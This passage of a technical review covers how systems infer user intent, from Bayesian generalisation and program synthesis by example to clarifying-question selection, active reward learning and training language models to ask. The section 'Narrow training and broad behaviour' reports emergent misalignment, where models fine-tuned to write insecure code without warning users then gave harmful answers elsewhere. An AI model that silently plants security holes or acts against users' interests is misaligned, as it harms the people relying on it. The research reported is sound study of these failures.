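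The Bayesian model variant that best fit o1-mini had no prior and used only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood. This explains why o1-mini generalized cautiously from one example. If the example is the number 10, the set containing only 10 has the highest likelihood, because it is the smallest set that includes the example. SQuID would generalize just as narrowly if its priors were equal.

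Padmanabhan and colleagues found the opposite fault in Llama 3 8B, which answered "yes" to 85 per cent of the questions about whether a number belonged, while people did so for 24 per cent. GPT-4o could already identify even, prime and square numbers almost perfectly, yet its answers improved when the prompt listed each number's properties or included worked examples of the reasoning, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain all such failures. A QBE system needs neither kind of help, because it looks the properties up in its tables.

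Inferring a person's preferences is closer to learning an objective. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, study a five-round task in which a model recommends one of three flights and is then shown which one the user prefers. The user's hidden preferences are weights on departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each weight has five possible values, so there are at most 625 combinations, few enough for an explicit Bayesian assistant to track them all.

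Before any training on the task, the language model Gemma 2 9B agreed with this assistant's recommendations at close to the chance rate of one in three. Fine-tuning on the users' true choices raised agreement to 69 per cent, and fine-tuning on the assistant's recommendations raised it to 84 per cent. The measure favours the second method, since it counts agreement with the same assistant that supplied the training data. But the model could also plausibly learn more from the assistant's guesses than from the right answers. In the early rounds, the right answer often depends on preferences that the user hasn't revealed yet, so the model can learn little from it about how to use the evidence so far.

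Tsvilodub and colleagues also used simple statistical probes to read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both fine-tuned models. The estimates were more accurate in the model trained on the assistant's recommendations, and transferring them into the other model closed part of the gap between the two. So researchers can partly uncover the candidates in a network, at least when they already know which preferences to look for. A probe for the weight on price, for example, would not reveal that a user cares about legroom.

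Training of this kind can cover more than one task. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had a language model invent more than 10,000 scenarios, such as a sports contest with only a few known results, and write a small probabilistic program for each. Running the program gave a posterior for each question about the scenario. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned smaller models on the whole posterior instead of a single answer, which made the models' estimates more accurate, including on kinds of scenario not seen in training.

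Greater general ability did not substitute for fine-tuning. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far more capable model from 2026, had larger errors on these questions than Llama 3 8B had before any fine-tuning. The errors are distances from the answers of programs that another language model wrote, so they may partly reflect debatable assumptions in those programs. But the fine-tuned models also came closer to human judgments, which don't depend on the programs.

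### Narrow training and broad behaviour

Fine-tuning examples can also be ambiguous about how widely they apply. In the best-known case, from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

The training examples fit the rule "put security holes in code" and also the much wider rule "act against people's interests". The size principle favours the narrower rule because it covers far less behaviour, and thousands of examples should leave the wider rule with almost no probability. The models partly followed the wider rule anyway. The same kind of code did not have this effect when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, so the apparent reason for the code affected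 what the models learned.

Training can also generalise too little. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on dilemmas that resembled the tests but came with few reasons, its misbehaviour on the tests barely fell. A developer who knows only the examples can't easily predict whether training will generalise too far or too little.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across test questions. They found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards, as one would expect if earlier training acts as a prior. They also tried different learning schedules to see whether the same data could produce a better-behaved model. None of the runs that fitted the narrow data equally well produced a model that behaved much better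 elsewhere.

### Keeping several readings alive

Another approach is to stop the network from settling on one reading too early. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) illustrates this with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that recognises the animals and one that recognises the backgrounds would both label every photograph correctly. The method, DivDis, has two stages:

1. Train a set of predictors that all fit the labelled examples but disagree as much as possible on new, unlabelled ones.
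2. Use a small amount of extra information to choose among them. The label of a single photograph of a cow in the desert is enough to separate the animal classifier from the background classifier.

DivDis gives a network something like the explicit candidate set in QBE, but a much smaller one. A version space can store 10³⁰ programs because they share parts, whereas DivDis has to train each predictor, and the designer has to decide how many to train. If three features besides the animal also fit the labels, two predictors might use two of those features and miss the animal. The unlabelled photographs also have to include cases that separate the readings, because if every new cow stands on grass too, the animal and background classifiers will give the same labels.

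The method was designed for classifiers. A search of recent preprints found no test of it on large language models, though one may exist. It would probably be harder to apply to them because two models can word the same answer differently. Training them to disagree could therefore produce models that differ in style rather than in objective.

The 2023 work on CoinRun also uses unlabelled cases. Its agent, ACE, continues training without reward in levels where the coin has moved, and learns to go back for the coin. These levels can show that the coin and the end of the level are separate, but not which one the designers wanted. ACE's preference for the coin must therefore come from its design or its earlier training, and a principal who wanted it to reach the end of the level would have to correct it.

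## Which question removes the most ambiguity about a query or program?

A system that can list its candidate queries or programs can ask the user a question instead of choosing the one its prior ranks highest. Showing users the candidates works badly if they can't read SQL or code. It is usually easier to ask about a piece of data that the candidates treat differently.

A program that keeps only the last word of a name and one that drops the first word both turn "Dan Suciu" into "Suciu". But the first turns "Mary Ann Lee" into "Lee" and the second turns it into "Ann Lee", so the user's answer for this name eliminates at least one of them. An input i on which two programs p₁ and p₂ give different outputs, p₁(i) ≠ p₂(i), is called a distinguishing input.

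*Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) describes a synthesiser that uses a constraint solver to find two programs that fit the examples so far, and an input for which their outputs differ. It then requests the correct output for that input, adds the answer to the examples and searches again. When no such input exists, the remaining programs all behave identically, so the system can return any of them.

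This method needs only two candidates at a time. With a longer list, some questions eliminate many more candidates than others.

### Eight candidates and four questions

Eight queries fitted the three funny actors, one for each combination of the filters "male", "American" and "more than 40 comedies". Suppose all eight are equally likely, and the system can choose anyone in the film database and ask whether they belong in the results.

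Two common measures of a question's value are expected information gain and disambiguation power. Expected information gain uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If candidate i has probability pᵢ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

which comes to 3 bits for eight equally probable candidates. The gain is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the answer. A question that splits the candidates 4–4 leaves four whatever the user says, or 2 bits, so it gains 1 bit. After a 7–1 split, there is a 7/8 chance that seven candidates remain (2.81 bits) and a 1/8 chance that only one does (0 bits). The average is 2.46 bits, so the gain is about 0.54.

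Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, look at the worst case instead. If answer i would leave the set of candidates Hᵢ out of the full set H, their disambiguation power is

DP = 1 − max |Hᵢ| / |H|

This is the share of candidates that a question is certain to eliminate. It is 0.5 for the 4–4 split and 0.125 for the 7–1 split.

| Person the system asks about | Queries that return them | Expected information gain | DP |
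|---|---|---|---|
| American woman, more than 40 comedies | 4 of 8 | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| British woman, more than 40 comedies | 2 of 8 | 0.81 bits | 0.25 |
| British woman, few comedies | 1 of 8 | 0.54 bits | 0.125 |
| Another American man, more than 40 comedies | 8 of 8 | 0 bits | 0 |

The best questions concern people who fail exactly one filter. An American woman with many comedies tests only "male", a British man with many comedies tests only "American", and an American man with few comedies tests only the comedy filter. Each question halves the list, so three of them always identify the query. Two yes-or-no questions aren't always enough, because their answers have only four possible combinations.

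Even splits aren't always available. Suppose the eight candidates were "everyone except Ann", "everyone except Bob" and so on for eight people. A question about any one person would separate one candidate from the other seven, so the system might need seven questions. By contrast, if the system only has to find which of 41 possible comedy thresholds the user has in mind, it can start with an actor who has about 20 comedies and keep halving the range. This takes at most six questions if the database has suitable actors.

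The two measures can disagree when some candidates are more probable than others. Suppose the query with no filters has a probability of one half and the other seven are equally likely. Asking about the British woman with few comedies now gains one bit, because the answer is equally likely to be yes or no, while asking about the American woman gains only 0.86 bits. Disambiguation power is still higher for the American woman, because it counts candidates without weighting them by probability. This makes it the safer measure when the prior is unreliable, but it may lead to questions about candidates that hardly anyone would want.

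### Choosing one question at a time

The best next question may not be part of the best sequence of questions. Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020) prove in *Information-theoretic User Interaction* that finding the plan that needs the fewest questions in the worst case is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. Practical systems therefore take a greedy approach, choosing the best next question, waiting for the answer and then choosing again.

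Tiwari and colleagues justify each greedy step with a rule about conditional entropy. Each candidate program gives a definite answer to each question, so all the uncertainty about the answer comes from uncertainty about the program. It follows that

entropy after the question = entropy before − entropy of the answer

The system therefore gains most from the question whose answer is hardest to predict. To find it, the system can add up the probabilities of the programs that give each output, without working out what would remain after each answer. No other single question would do better on average, but choosing each question this way doesn't guarantee that the whole sequence is optimal.

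Even this calculation is too large for a realistic program space, and a dataset may have tens of thousands of rows to ask about, so Tiwari and colleagues sample some highly ranked programs and some random ones, group rows that look alike, and consider only a few rows from each group.

The evaluation used 791 text-transformation tasks and simulated the user with the known correct outputs. In the baseline, the simulated user had to find and correct a row that the current program got wrong. Only 11 tasks were finished after one round, and the user had to find 4,840 mistakes in total. When the system grouped the rows by what the top program did to them and then chose which ones to ask about, it finished 409 tasks after one round and left 193 mistakes for the user to find. It also asked 276 questions about rows the current program already handled correctly.

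A version that considered nearly every row left only three mistakes, but it asked 5,082 of these apparently needless questions. A missed mistake is usually worse than an extra question, since the user may never notice the mistake. But people who keep confirming correct results may lose patience or stop reading carefully.

### Questions about database queries

The simplest question to ask about a database query is whether a particular row belongs in the answer. *Interactive Inference of Join Queries* (Bonifati, Ciucanu and Staworko, 2014) illustrates this with a travel agent who wants to combine flights and hotels into packages. The flight table lists each flight's origin, destination and airline. The hotel table lists each hotel's city and, for some hotels, an airline whose passengers get a discount. Four flights and three hotels make 12 possible packages.

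A join condition might require any combination of equalities between flight columns and hotel columns. Here there are six possible equalities, so there are 2⁶ = 64 candidate conditions. Suppose the agent accepts an Air France flight from Paris to Lille with a hotel in Lille that gives Air France passengers a discount. Only two of the equalities hold for this package: the destination matches the city, and the airline matches the discount. This one positive example therefore cuts the 64 candidates to four, which require both equalities, only the first, only the second, or neither.

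The system could next ask about a flight to Paris with a Paris hotel that has no discount. Two of the four remaining queries return this package and two don't. If the agent rejects it, the two queries left both require the discount, and one also requires the hotel to be at the destination. Asking about a package with a discount but a hotel in the wrong city separates them. The agent has then labelled three of the 12 packages.

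Many of the other packages are what Bonifati and colleagues call uninformative, because every remaining candidate treats them the same way. For joins of this kind, a system can quickly identify uninformative packages and avoid asking about them. But if the user sees only part of each result, such as the flights without the hotels, deciding whether any query fits the labels becomes NP-complete, because the labels no longer show which hotel made a flight acceptable.

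*Learning Join Queries from User Examples* (Bonifati, Ciucanu and Staworko, 2016) extends the method to any number of tables and to conditions joined by "or". For instance, an agent might want a discounted hotel in either the departure city or the destination. Accepting two of the same 12 packages and rejecting two others is enough to infer this query.

In 2013, Azza Abouzied and colleagues developed algorithms that ask the user questions to identify queries with words such as "every" and "some". A request for films with American actors could mean that all the actors are American or that at least one is, and asking whether a film with a mixed cast qualifies shows which is meant. For some classes of these queries, the algorithms use an optimal number of questions. AIDE, an interactive system, has the user mark sample rows as relevant or irrelevant and uses the answers to decide which part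 of the data to sample next.

A system can also ask questions to clarify a request written in plain English. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose several SQL queries with a probability for each. The system compares the queries piece by piece and asks about the difference with the highest expected information gain.

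One of their examples is "List employees who joined after 2020 in sales". The model generates four possible queries with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, for an entropy of 1.92 bits. Only the last query includes the marketing department, so asking about marketing gains 0.72 bits of information. The first two queries include people who joined during 2020 and the other two don't, so asking about the date splits the probability 0.6 to 0.4 and gains 0.97 bits.

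Qiu and colleagues compared ways of choosing questions on 290 requests for which the model gave no query a probability of 0.7 or more. The final queries returned the right result 76.6 per cent of the time when the system chose questions by expected information gain, 73.4 per cent when it ignored the probabilities of the different answers, and 70.1 per cent when it chose questions at random. The gain over random choice was a fairly modest 6.5 percentage points.

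### Browsing programs or answering questions

Mayer and colleagues compared asking the user questions with letting the user browse candidate programs. Their system, FlashProg, extracts data from text files. A user might highlight one author in a bibliography, and the system tries to find the rest. In the browsing version, FlashProg describes its top program in English and offers alternatives for each part, so the user can replace "ending at the first dot" with another rule. Version space algebra makes these alternatives quick to look up.

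In the questioning version, FlashProg swaps parts of its top program for highly ranked alternatives, runs the resulting programs on the user's file and looks for the first place where their outputs differ. It might then ask whether to highlight "D. Richards", "C. D. Richards" or nothing. The answer becomes a new positive or negative example. The system doesn't try to find the most informative question, but it never needed more than five rounds for a single field in the study.

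Twenty-nine people extracted data from three files: a list of banks, a page of Amazon search results and a log from a biology experiment. Each person used a different version of the tool for each file, including a basic version with neither aid. Mayer and colleagues counted errors at points in each file that they had chosen in advance as places where programs were likely to go wrong.

People made fewer errors with questions than with the basic version (p = 0.01). They also made fewer with browsing, though the evidence is weaker (p = 0.06). The two aids didn't differ significantly, and neither measurably changed completion time. More than 50 other people started the study but didn't finish, so those who completed all three tasks may have been unusually patient or keen on the tool.

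The clearest difference was that 27 of the 29 participants used the questions when they were available, but only 13 looked at the program descriptions. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the questions 5.4 for usefulness and browsing 4.2. Most had programming experience, so fear of code probably doesn't explain the low interest in browsing. A question points people to a specific doubt, so they don't have to suspect a mistake before looking for it, as they do when browsing a program. People were slightly more confident in the results with questions (p = 0.07), but no more willing to trust the program on new files.

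Experienced programmers can also give feedback on code directly. In *Programming Not Only by Example*, Peleg, Shoham and Yahav (2017) let them mark parts of a candidate program to keep or remove. When the task is to find the most common pair of letters in a text, a programmer may see at once that an instruction to take the last two characters is useless. To rule it out with an example, the programmer would have to invent a text in which the last two characters are the wrong answer. Examples also can't rule out a step that never changes the output.

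In a study with 32 developers, Peleg and colleagues found that people gave this kind of feedback much faster than examples and strongly preferred it. But those who couldn't give any examples were more likely to accept a wrong program. Code that looks right can still do the wrong thing, so people also need to check what it does to data.

### Choosing an answer instead of writing one

An informative question helps little if people answer it wrongly. Many systems ask the user to write the correct output for an input, and the inputs that distinguish between the most candidate programs are often complicated. Barnaby and colleagues describe several mistakes people made in such tasks. One person had to count the messages each address had sent and received, and wrote 2 instead of 3. Another converted a nested data file and left out an entry with a missing number, which the intended program would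 have kept with an empty value. In photographs, people overlooked a partly hidden bicycle in the background, or had to judge whether a person was "above" it.

Their tool, Socrates, asks multiple-choice questions about behaviour instead. In their main example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photographs except her own. She edits one photograph in which she is blonde, smiling and not the person furthest left. At least four programs fit: blur everyone except Alice, everyone who isn't smiling, everyone who isn't blonde, or everyone who isn't furthest left. (The last program doesn't quite match the description of the photograph, but Barnaby and colleagues include it among their candidates.)

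Socrates describes an imaginary photograph in which Alice looks as before, person X is smiling and furthest left but not blonde, and person Y is blonde but neither smiling nor furthest left. It then asks whose faces should stay visible: only Alice's, Alice's and X's, Alice's and Y's, or none of these combinations. Each of the four programs leads to a different answer, so this one question distinguishes all of them. If the programs are equally probable, the question provides 2 bits of information and has a disambiguation power of 0.75, both higher than any yes-or-no question can achieve.

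The system still has to keep its questions readable. Barnaby and colleagues give each question a score of

DP − λ × complexity

where complexity counts the separate conditions in the question and its answers, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Suppose λ is 0.02. A question that splits eight candidates 4–4 but needs ten conditions scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. One that splits them 5–3 with three conditions scores 0.375 − 0.06 = 0.315, so the system prefers it. In practice, Socrates chooses the situation first and the answers afterwards, because optimising both together would take too long. A language model then turns the logical conditions into English.

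Describing situations in words also helps when no existing row separates two queries. In the film database, for example, everyone with more than 40 comedies was American, so a system like Socrates could ask about an imaginary British actor with 41 comedies.

Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on 157 tasks in four areas: transforming tables, transforming nested data files, editing photographs and searching for photographs. It found the right program every time, usually after four to six questions. Two earlier labelling methods failed on about 23 per cent of the table and data-file tasks, including more than a third of the data-file tasks. Another earlier method failed on about 15 per cent of the photograph tasks. Most failures happened because these methods could ask only about a fixed set of inputs and stopped once the remaining programs agreed on that set, even if the programs differed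 on other inputs.

In a separate study of whether people could answer the questions, eighteen computer science students did tasks with both Socrates and a labelling method. They answered 88.5 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly and 64.1 per cent of the labelling questions, and overall answer times were similar. Guessing is easier with multiple choice, but it can't explain the whole difference. Replacing every labelling error with a guess among four options would have raised accuracy only to about 73 per cent.

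### A complete list and a reliable user

The perfect score came from a test in which a computer answered every question correctly and the list of candidate programs always contained the right one. Barnaby and colleagues prove that their method must succeed under those conditions if the list is finite, but neither condition is guaranteed in ordinary use.

A system that eliminates candidates may not recover from even one wrong answer, and the chance of at least one human error grows with each question. If each answer has an 88.5 per cent chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that four answers are all right is about 61 per cent. At 64.1 per cent, the accuracy for labelling, that chance falls to about 17 per cent.

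Efficient questioning also makes such errors harder to detect. Every answer to an informative question fits at least one remaining candidate, so a mistake never produces a contradiction. In the flight example, the agent had accepted a package that met both equalities, so every remaining query also returned a discounted New York hotel with a flight to New York. Asking about that package could not have narrowed the candidates, but a rejection would have revealed a problem. A few redundant questions may therefore be worth the user's time.

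A system can instead lower the probability of the candidates that an answer contradicts, without eliminating them, but each answer then provides less information. If the user is right 90 per cent of the time, a 4–4 question gains only 0.53 bits, slightly less than a 7–1 question that the user always answers correctly. Resolving 3 bits of uncertainty would then take at least six questions instead of three.

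Even perfect answers to a system's questions don't help if the right query isn't among the candidates. When infinitely many queries fit the examples, as can happen in Gilad and Moskovitch's system, designers have to limit the list of candidates. Qiu and colleagues' system considers only the queries that its language model proposes. In a test on deliberately ambiguous requests, the benchmark's annotations supplied the answers to the system's questions, but only about 65 per cent of the system's final queries returned the right result. Some of the errors probably occurred because the right query wasn't on the list.

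Disagreement between candidates can't reveal a mistake they all share. Tiwari and colleagues give the example of a user who turns "12 in" into "12" in a column that also contains "30 cm". Most candidate programs will turn "30 cm" into "30", so a system that looks only for disagreement is unlikely to ask about it. But the user may want centimetres converted to inches. Grouping rows by appearance can lead the system to ask about a row with a different unit even when the programs agree.

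An option such as "none of these" can also reveal a missing candidate, but only if the system interprets it that way. In the photograph example, Socrates would settle on the program that leaves only the person furthest left visible after that answer, even if Alice chose it because she wanted something that wasn't on the list.

The user also has to know the answer. Gonçalves and Jagadish (2016), in *Bsmooth*, asked ten people what "tom hanks" referred to in a search of a film database. The system had preselected "name of a character". Eight people changed this to the name of a person, one kept it, and one chose general information about a film. All ten were interpreting someone else's search, which is harder than explaining one's own. But even the person who typed "Dan Suciu, Sam Madden" may not have decided whether the list should include a roboticist with one paper on databases.

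## Can clarifying questions settle what a principal wants?

Two demonstrations of carrying coffee past a laptop left three objectives possible, with weights of −1, 0 and +1 on keeping the mug level. The robot can tell them apart by showing the person two paths that differ in the mug's tilt and asking which is better. Active reward learning is the study of how a system should choose such questions.

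### What a robot can ask

Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have the robot pick a state and ask what the demonstrator would do there. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Use Bayesian IRL to draw many reward functions from the posterior, so that more probable ones turn up more often.
2. Work out the best policy for each of them.
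3. In every state, measure how much these policies disagree about each action.
4. Ask for the demonstrator's action in the state with the most disagreement, and add the answer to the demonstrations.

The method compares policies rather than rewards because uncertainty about the reward doesn't always affect the choice of action. If only one action is available in a state, the demonstrator will take it under every reward function, so asking about that state is pointless.

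Some tasks, such as guiding a robot arm with many joints, take skill to demonstrate, and few people could say what score a path deserves. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) instead asks people to compare two paths. The system generates both paths and chooses them so that the answer will rule out as many reward functions as possible. In simulated driving, it found the right reward function faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't generate their own paths.

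A system can also ask about reward functions directly. Designers often adjust a reward function until an AI system behaves well in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) treats the result as a proxy that shows only what the designer wants in the training environment. In its example, Alice likes cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. At first she rewards only low prices, and her shopping agent picks a $6 flight with a stopover over a $7 nonstop one. She adds a penalty for stopovers, the agent picks the $7 flight, and she considers the reward function finished. Later, with other flights on offer, the agent buys an overnight flight because her reward function doesn't penalize them.

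To prevent this, Mindermann and colleagues' system would ask Alice to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One picks the $6 red-eye, and the other picks an $8 daytime flight. Alice prefers the $7 flight to both, so she would never have demonstrated a preference between them. But her choice of the $8 flight shows that saving $2 doesn't make up for flying overnight.

Comparisons between poor options can reveal more than a demonstration of the best one. Picking the best of five reward functions has five possible outcomes, but comparing them in pairs could reveal the full ranking, which is one of 120 possible orders. Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers. After as few as five questions about small, randomly chosen sets of reward functions, the system performed better in new environments than it did after the designer chose once from the full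 set. Choosing the sets for their information gain improved the results further.

### When an unpredictable answer teaches nothing

With programs, the best question was the one whose answer was hardest for the system to predict, because each candidate program gives a definite output. People comparing two paths are less consistent, and *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows the problem with ignoring this. Suppose a robot is learning how fast a person wants it to move, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible. To split that range in half, it would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which hardly anyone could tell apart.

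The problem comes from volume removal, the rule Sadigh and colleagues used to choose questions. It scores a question by how much probability the answer is expected to remove from the candidates, without correcting for answers that are noise. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question comparing two identical paths gets the highest possible score. In practice, the rule works only because the search usually stops at another question before finding this one.

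Expected information gain avoids the problem. For noisy answers it equals

robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's average uncertainty when answering

The coffee example shows how this works. Suppose the three remaining objectives are equally probable, and the person chooses between paths with the usual noise at β = 2. The robot offers two paths that differ only in how level they hold the mug:

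| Difference between the paths | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.1 units | 1 bit | 0.995 bits | 0.005 bits |
| 1 unit | 1 bit | 0.68 bits | 0.32 bits |
| 3 units | 1 bit | 0.35 bits | 0.65 bits |

The robot can't predict the answer to any of the four questions, so volume removal scores them equally. Information gain is highest for the last, which is also the easiest to answer for anyone who cares about the mug. But the gain can't exceed two thirds of a bit, because a person who doesn't care will answer at random however much the paths differ. If the person picks the more level path, the robot can practically rule out that they dislike a level mug, but there is still a one-in-three chance that they don't care. An "about equal" option, which Bıyık and colleagues also consider, would help.

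*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) supports this with both simulations and studies of people. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by information gain. Volume removal produced several questions whose options people couldn't distinguish, while information gain produced none and learned faster.

The same mistake can stop a robot from learning anything. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that requests whole demonstrations from the places where the demonstrator's actions are hardest to predict. One of the paper's grids has a "jail" that nobody can leave. Every action there is equally good, so the demonstrator acts at random, and the method keeps requesting demonstrations from the jail.

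### Better-aimed questions

Researchers have recently tried to aim questions at the gaps in the demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from the fact that people can't attend to everything at once. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may steer carefully around the laptop but pay little attention to how close the mug gets to a person. Ordinary Bayesian IRL would infer a preference from that inattention, and the robot would use its first questions to correct the error.

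Their robot sorts the features into three groups before it asks anything. For features the person handled consistently, it keeps what it has learned. For relevant features the person handled inconsistently, it replaces what it has learned with a flat prior. For features a language model judges irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple, it sets the weight close to zero. The robot then chooses questions by information gain, which automatically leads it to ask about the neglected features. It also tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks them to concentrate on those.

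In simulation, the new prior beat standard active learning by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with people, the prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and the two worked better together. However, an answer that focuses on closeness to the person doesn't directly show how the person would weigh closeness against the laptop.

Choosing questions well matters more as reward functions grow. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) makes it practical to choose questions by information gain when the reward function is a neural network. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) counts how many comparisons a simulated robot needs before it predicts preferences with 10 per cent error. The robot needed 958 comparisons with random questions, 563 with questions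 chosen by information gain, and 413 with questions concentrated on the boundaries between preferred and rejected outcomes. At ten seconds each, even 413 comparisons would take a person over an hour.

### Questions from language models

A robot's designer can list the features that matter, but nobody can list everything a user might want from a language model. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, define ambiguity without such a list. A request contains some requirements, such as what a piece of code must do. Let H be all the solutions that meet the stated requirements, and H* the solutions that the user would actually accept. The request is ambiguous if

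H* ⊊ H

meaning that some solutions meet every stated requirement but wouldn't satisfy the user. H is the candidate set, and each answer adds a requirement that shrinks it.

Since H may be endless, the method works with a sample:

1. The model proposes a number of different solutions that meet the requirements so far.
2. It proposes several questions.
3. It works out how each sampled solution would answer each question.
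4. It asks the question that divides the solutions most evenly, adds the user's answer to the requirements and starts again.

An even split is best if all the solutions are equally probable. Kobalczyk and colleagues assume they are, because a model's probabilities reflect what is common in its training rather than what this user wants. They justify the procedure by arguing that models have seen far more solutions than clarifying questions, so they should be better at producing and comparing solutions than at thinking of a good question directly.

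They tested the method on a ten-round version of twenty questions, with 15 animals to guess. In each round, the model sampled 20 animals and five questions. With GPT-3.5-turbo, choosing the question that split the sampled animals most evenly led to the right animal sooner than letting the model pick a question directly. Weighting the animals by the model's own probabilities did significantly worse. But using probabilities improved the results in the SQL study by Qiu and colleagues, so whether a system should trust them seems to depend on the task.

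In programming tasks, a question either gave the user a test case to confirm or reject, or gave an input and asked for the output. These questions are close to the distinguishing inputs of programming by example, except that a language model proposes the programs. Over 48 tasks, four questions chosen by even splitting led to more correct programs than four questions the model made up. Supplying outputs could be more informative than confirming tests, as the theory predicts, but it would be more work for a person. In these experiments, the correct program supplied every answer.

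Even splitting helped the more capable GPT-4o-mini less, on both animals and code. All these models are now old, and current ones may gain less from the procedure.

### Finding the one missing fact

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests question-asking on problems that have a definite right question. Each problem lacks one fact needed to solve it, and the model must choose a question from a list. A simple example is "Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many does she have now?" The right question is how many eggs she had at first. The harder problems involve chains of logical rules, or stacks of blocks whose starting positions are only partly known. The table shows how often the models chose a right question without worked examples or special prompting.

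| | Logic | Planning | Maths in equations | Maths in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 50% | 42% | 98% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37% | 47% | 97% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 24% | 97% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30% | 8% | 95% | 91% |
| Simple search, ten steps deep | 99.8% | 94% | 100% | 100% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026. The more lasting result is that a model can be able to solve a problem without knowing what is missing from it. When Li and colleagues kept only the problems that a model could solve once it had the missing fact, accuracy on logic hardly changed. Accuracy on planning rose, but no model got above 54 per cent. Models also rarely chose "not sure" on planning problems when they had the option.

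The last row of the table shows that a simple search finds nearly all the right questions. Database systems have the same advantage because they can work through an explicit list of candidates. But the search needs the problem stated as variables and rules, and a principal's wishes rarely come in that form.

### Training models when to ask and what to ask

A useful assistant also has to notice when it doesn't need to ask. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a method called CIGAsk. In one of their examples, a user asks "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" about a table with figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model guided only by a prompt asked "Could you provide more context?", got the same question back, and gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant.

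CIGAsk adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct final answer. The first scores the content of the model's question. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the reward increases with how much the reply raises that probability. The copy is frozen because results were much worse when the model being trained scored its own questions. The second reward depends on whether the request needed a question. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for not asking about one or for asking about a clear one.

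The table gives results on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. The answer score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Method | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt the model to decide | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Train on sample conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
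| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for what to ask | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for when to ask | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |

Always asking first gave the worst answers, and a model left to decide for itself asked more often about clear requests than about ambiguous ones. CIGAsk is far better, but roughly three in five of its questions on PACIFIC would still be unnecessary. About 160 of every 1,000 PACIFIC requests are ambiguous. The trained model would ask for clarification on about 140 of these and on about 218 of the 840 clear requests. It asked much less often on two sets of general-knowledge questions, 5.6 and 9.4 per cent of the time.

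The training data for CIGAsk needs labels showing which requests are ambiguous. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) avoids the need for these labels by having five different language models answer the same request. If the answers mean the same thing, the request is probably clear, and if they diverge, something is probably missing. The system groups the answers by meaning and flags the request if the entropy across the groups is at least 0.45. One differing answer out of five gives an entropy of 0.5 (using natural logarithms), so any disagreement is enough to flag the request. Another model separately judges whether the request lacks essential information, and a further model resolves conflicts between the two signals.

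For each ambiguous request, the system then drafts three questions, simulates a reply to each, and keeps the question whose reply brings the five models closest to agreement. Yang and colleagues used about 10,000 examples made this way to train a single model, which can interact with users without the five models.

On the ClariLM benchmark, CLAIM decided correctly whether to ask a clarifying question 81.9 per cent of the time. An earlier system, also called ClariLM, scored 81.3 per cent with about 120,000 training examples, and the best model without special training scored 77.8 per cent. On IN3, a set of vague task instructions, CLAIM scored 87.0 per cent and the earlier system 89.7 per cent. On CLAMBER, a broad test of ambiguity, CLAIM was slightly ahead of the earlier system with 65.2 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing at random.

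Selecting questions by how much agreement they produce helped the model ask about the right missing detail. At an intermediate stage of training, its questions on the ClariLM benchmark did so 55 per cent of the time with this selection and 43 per cent without it.

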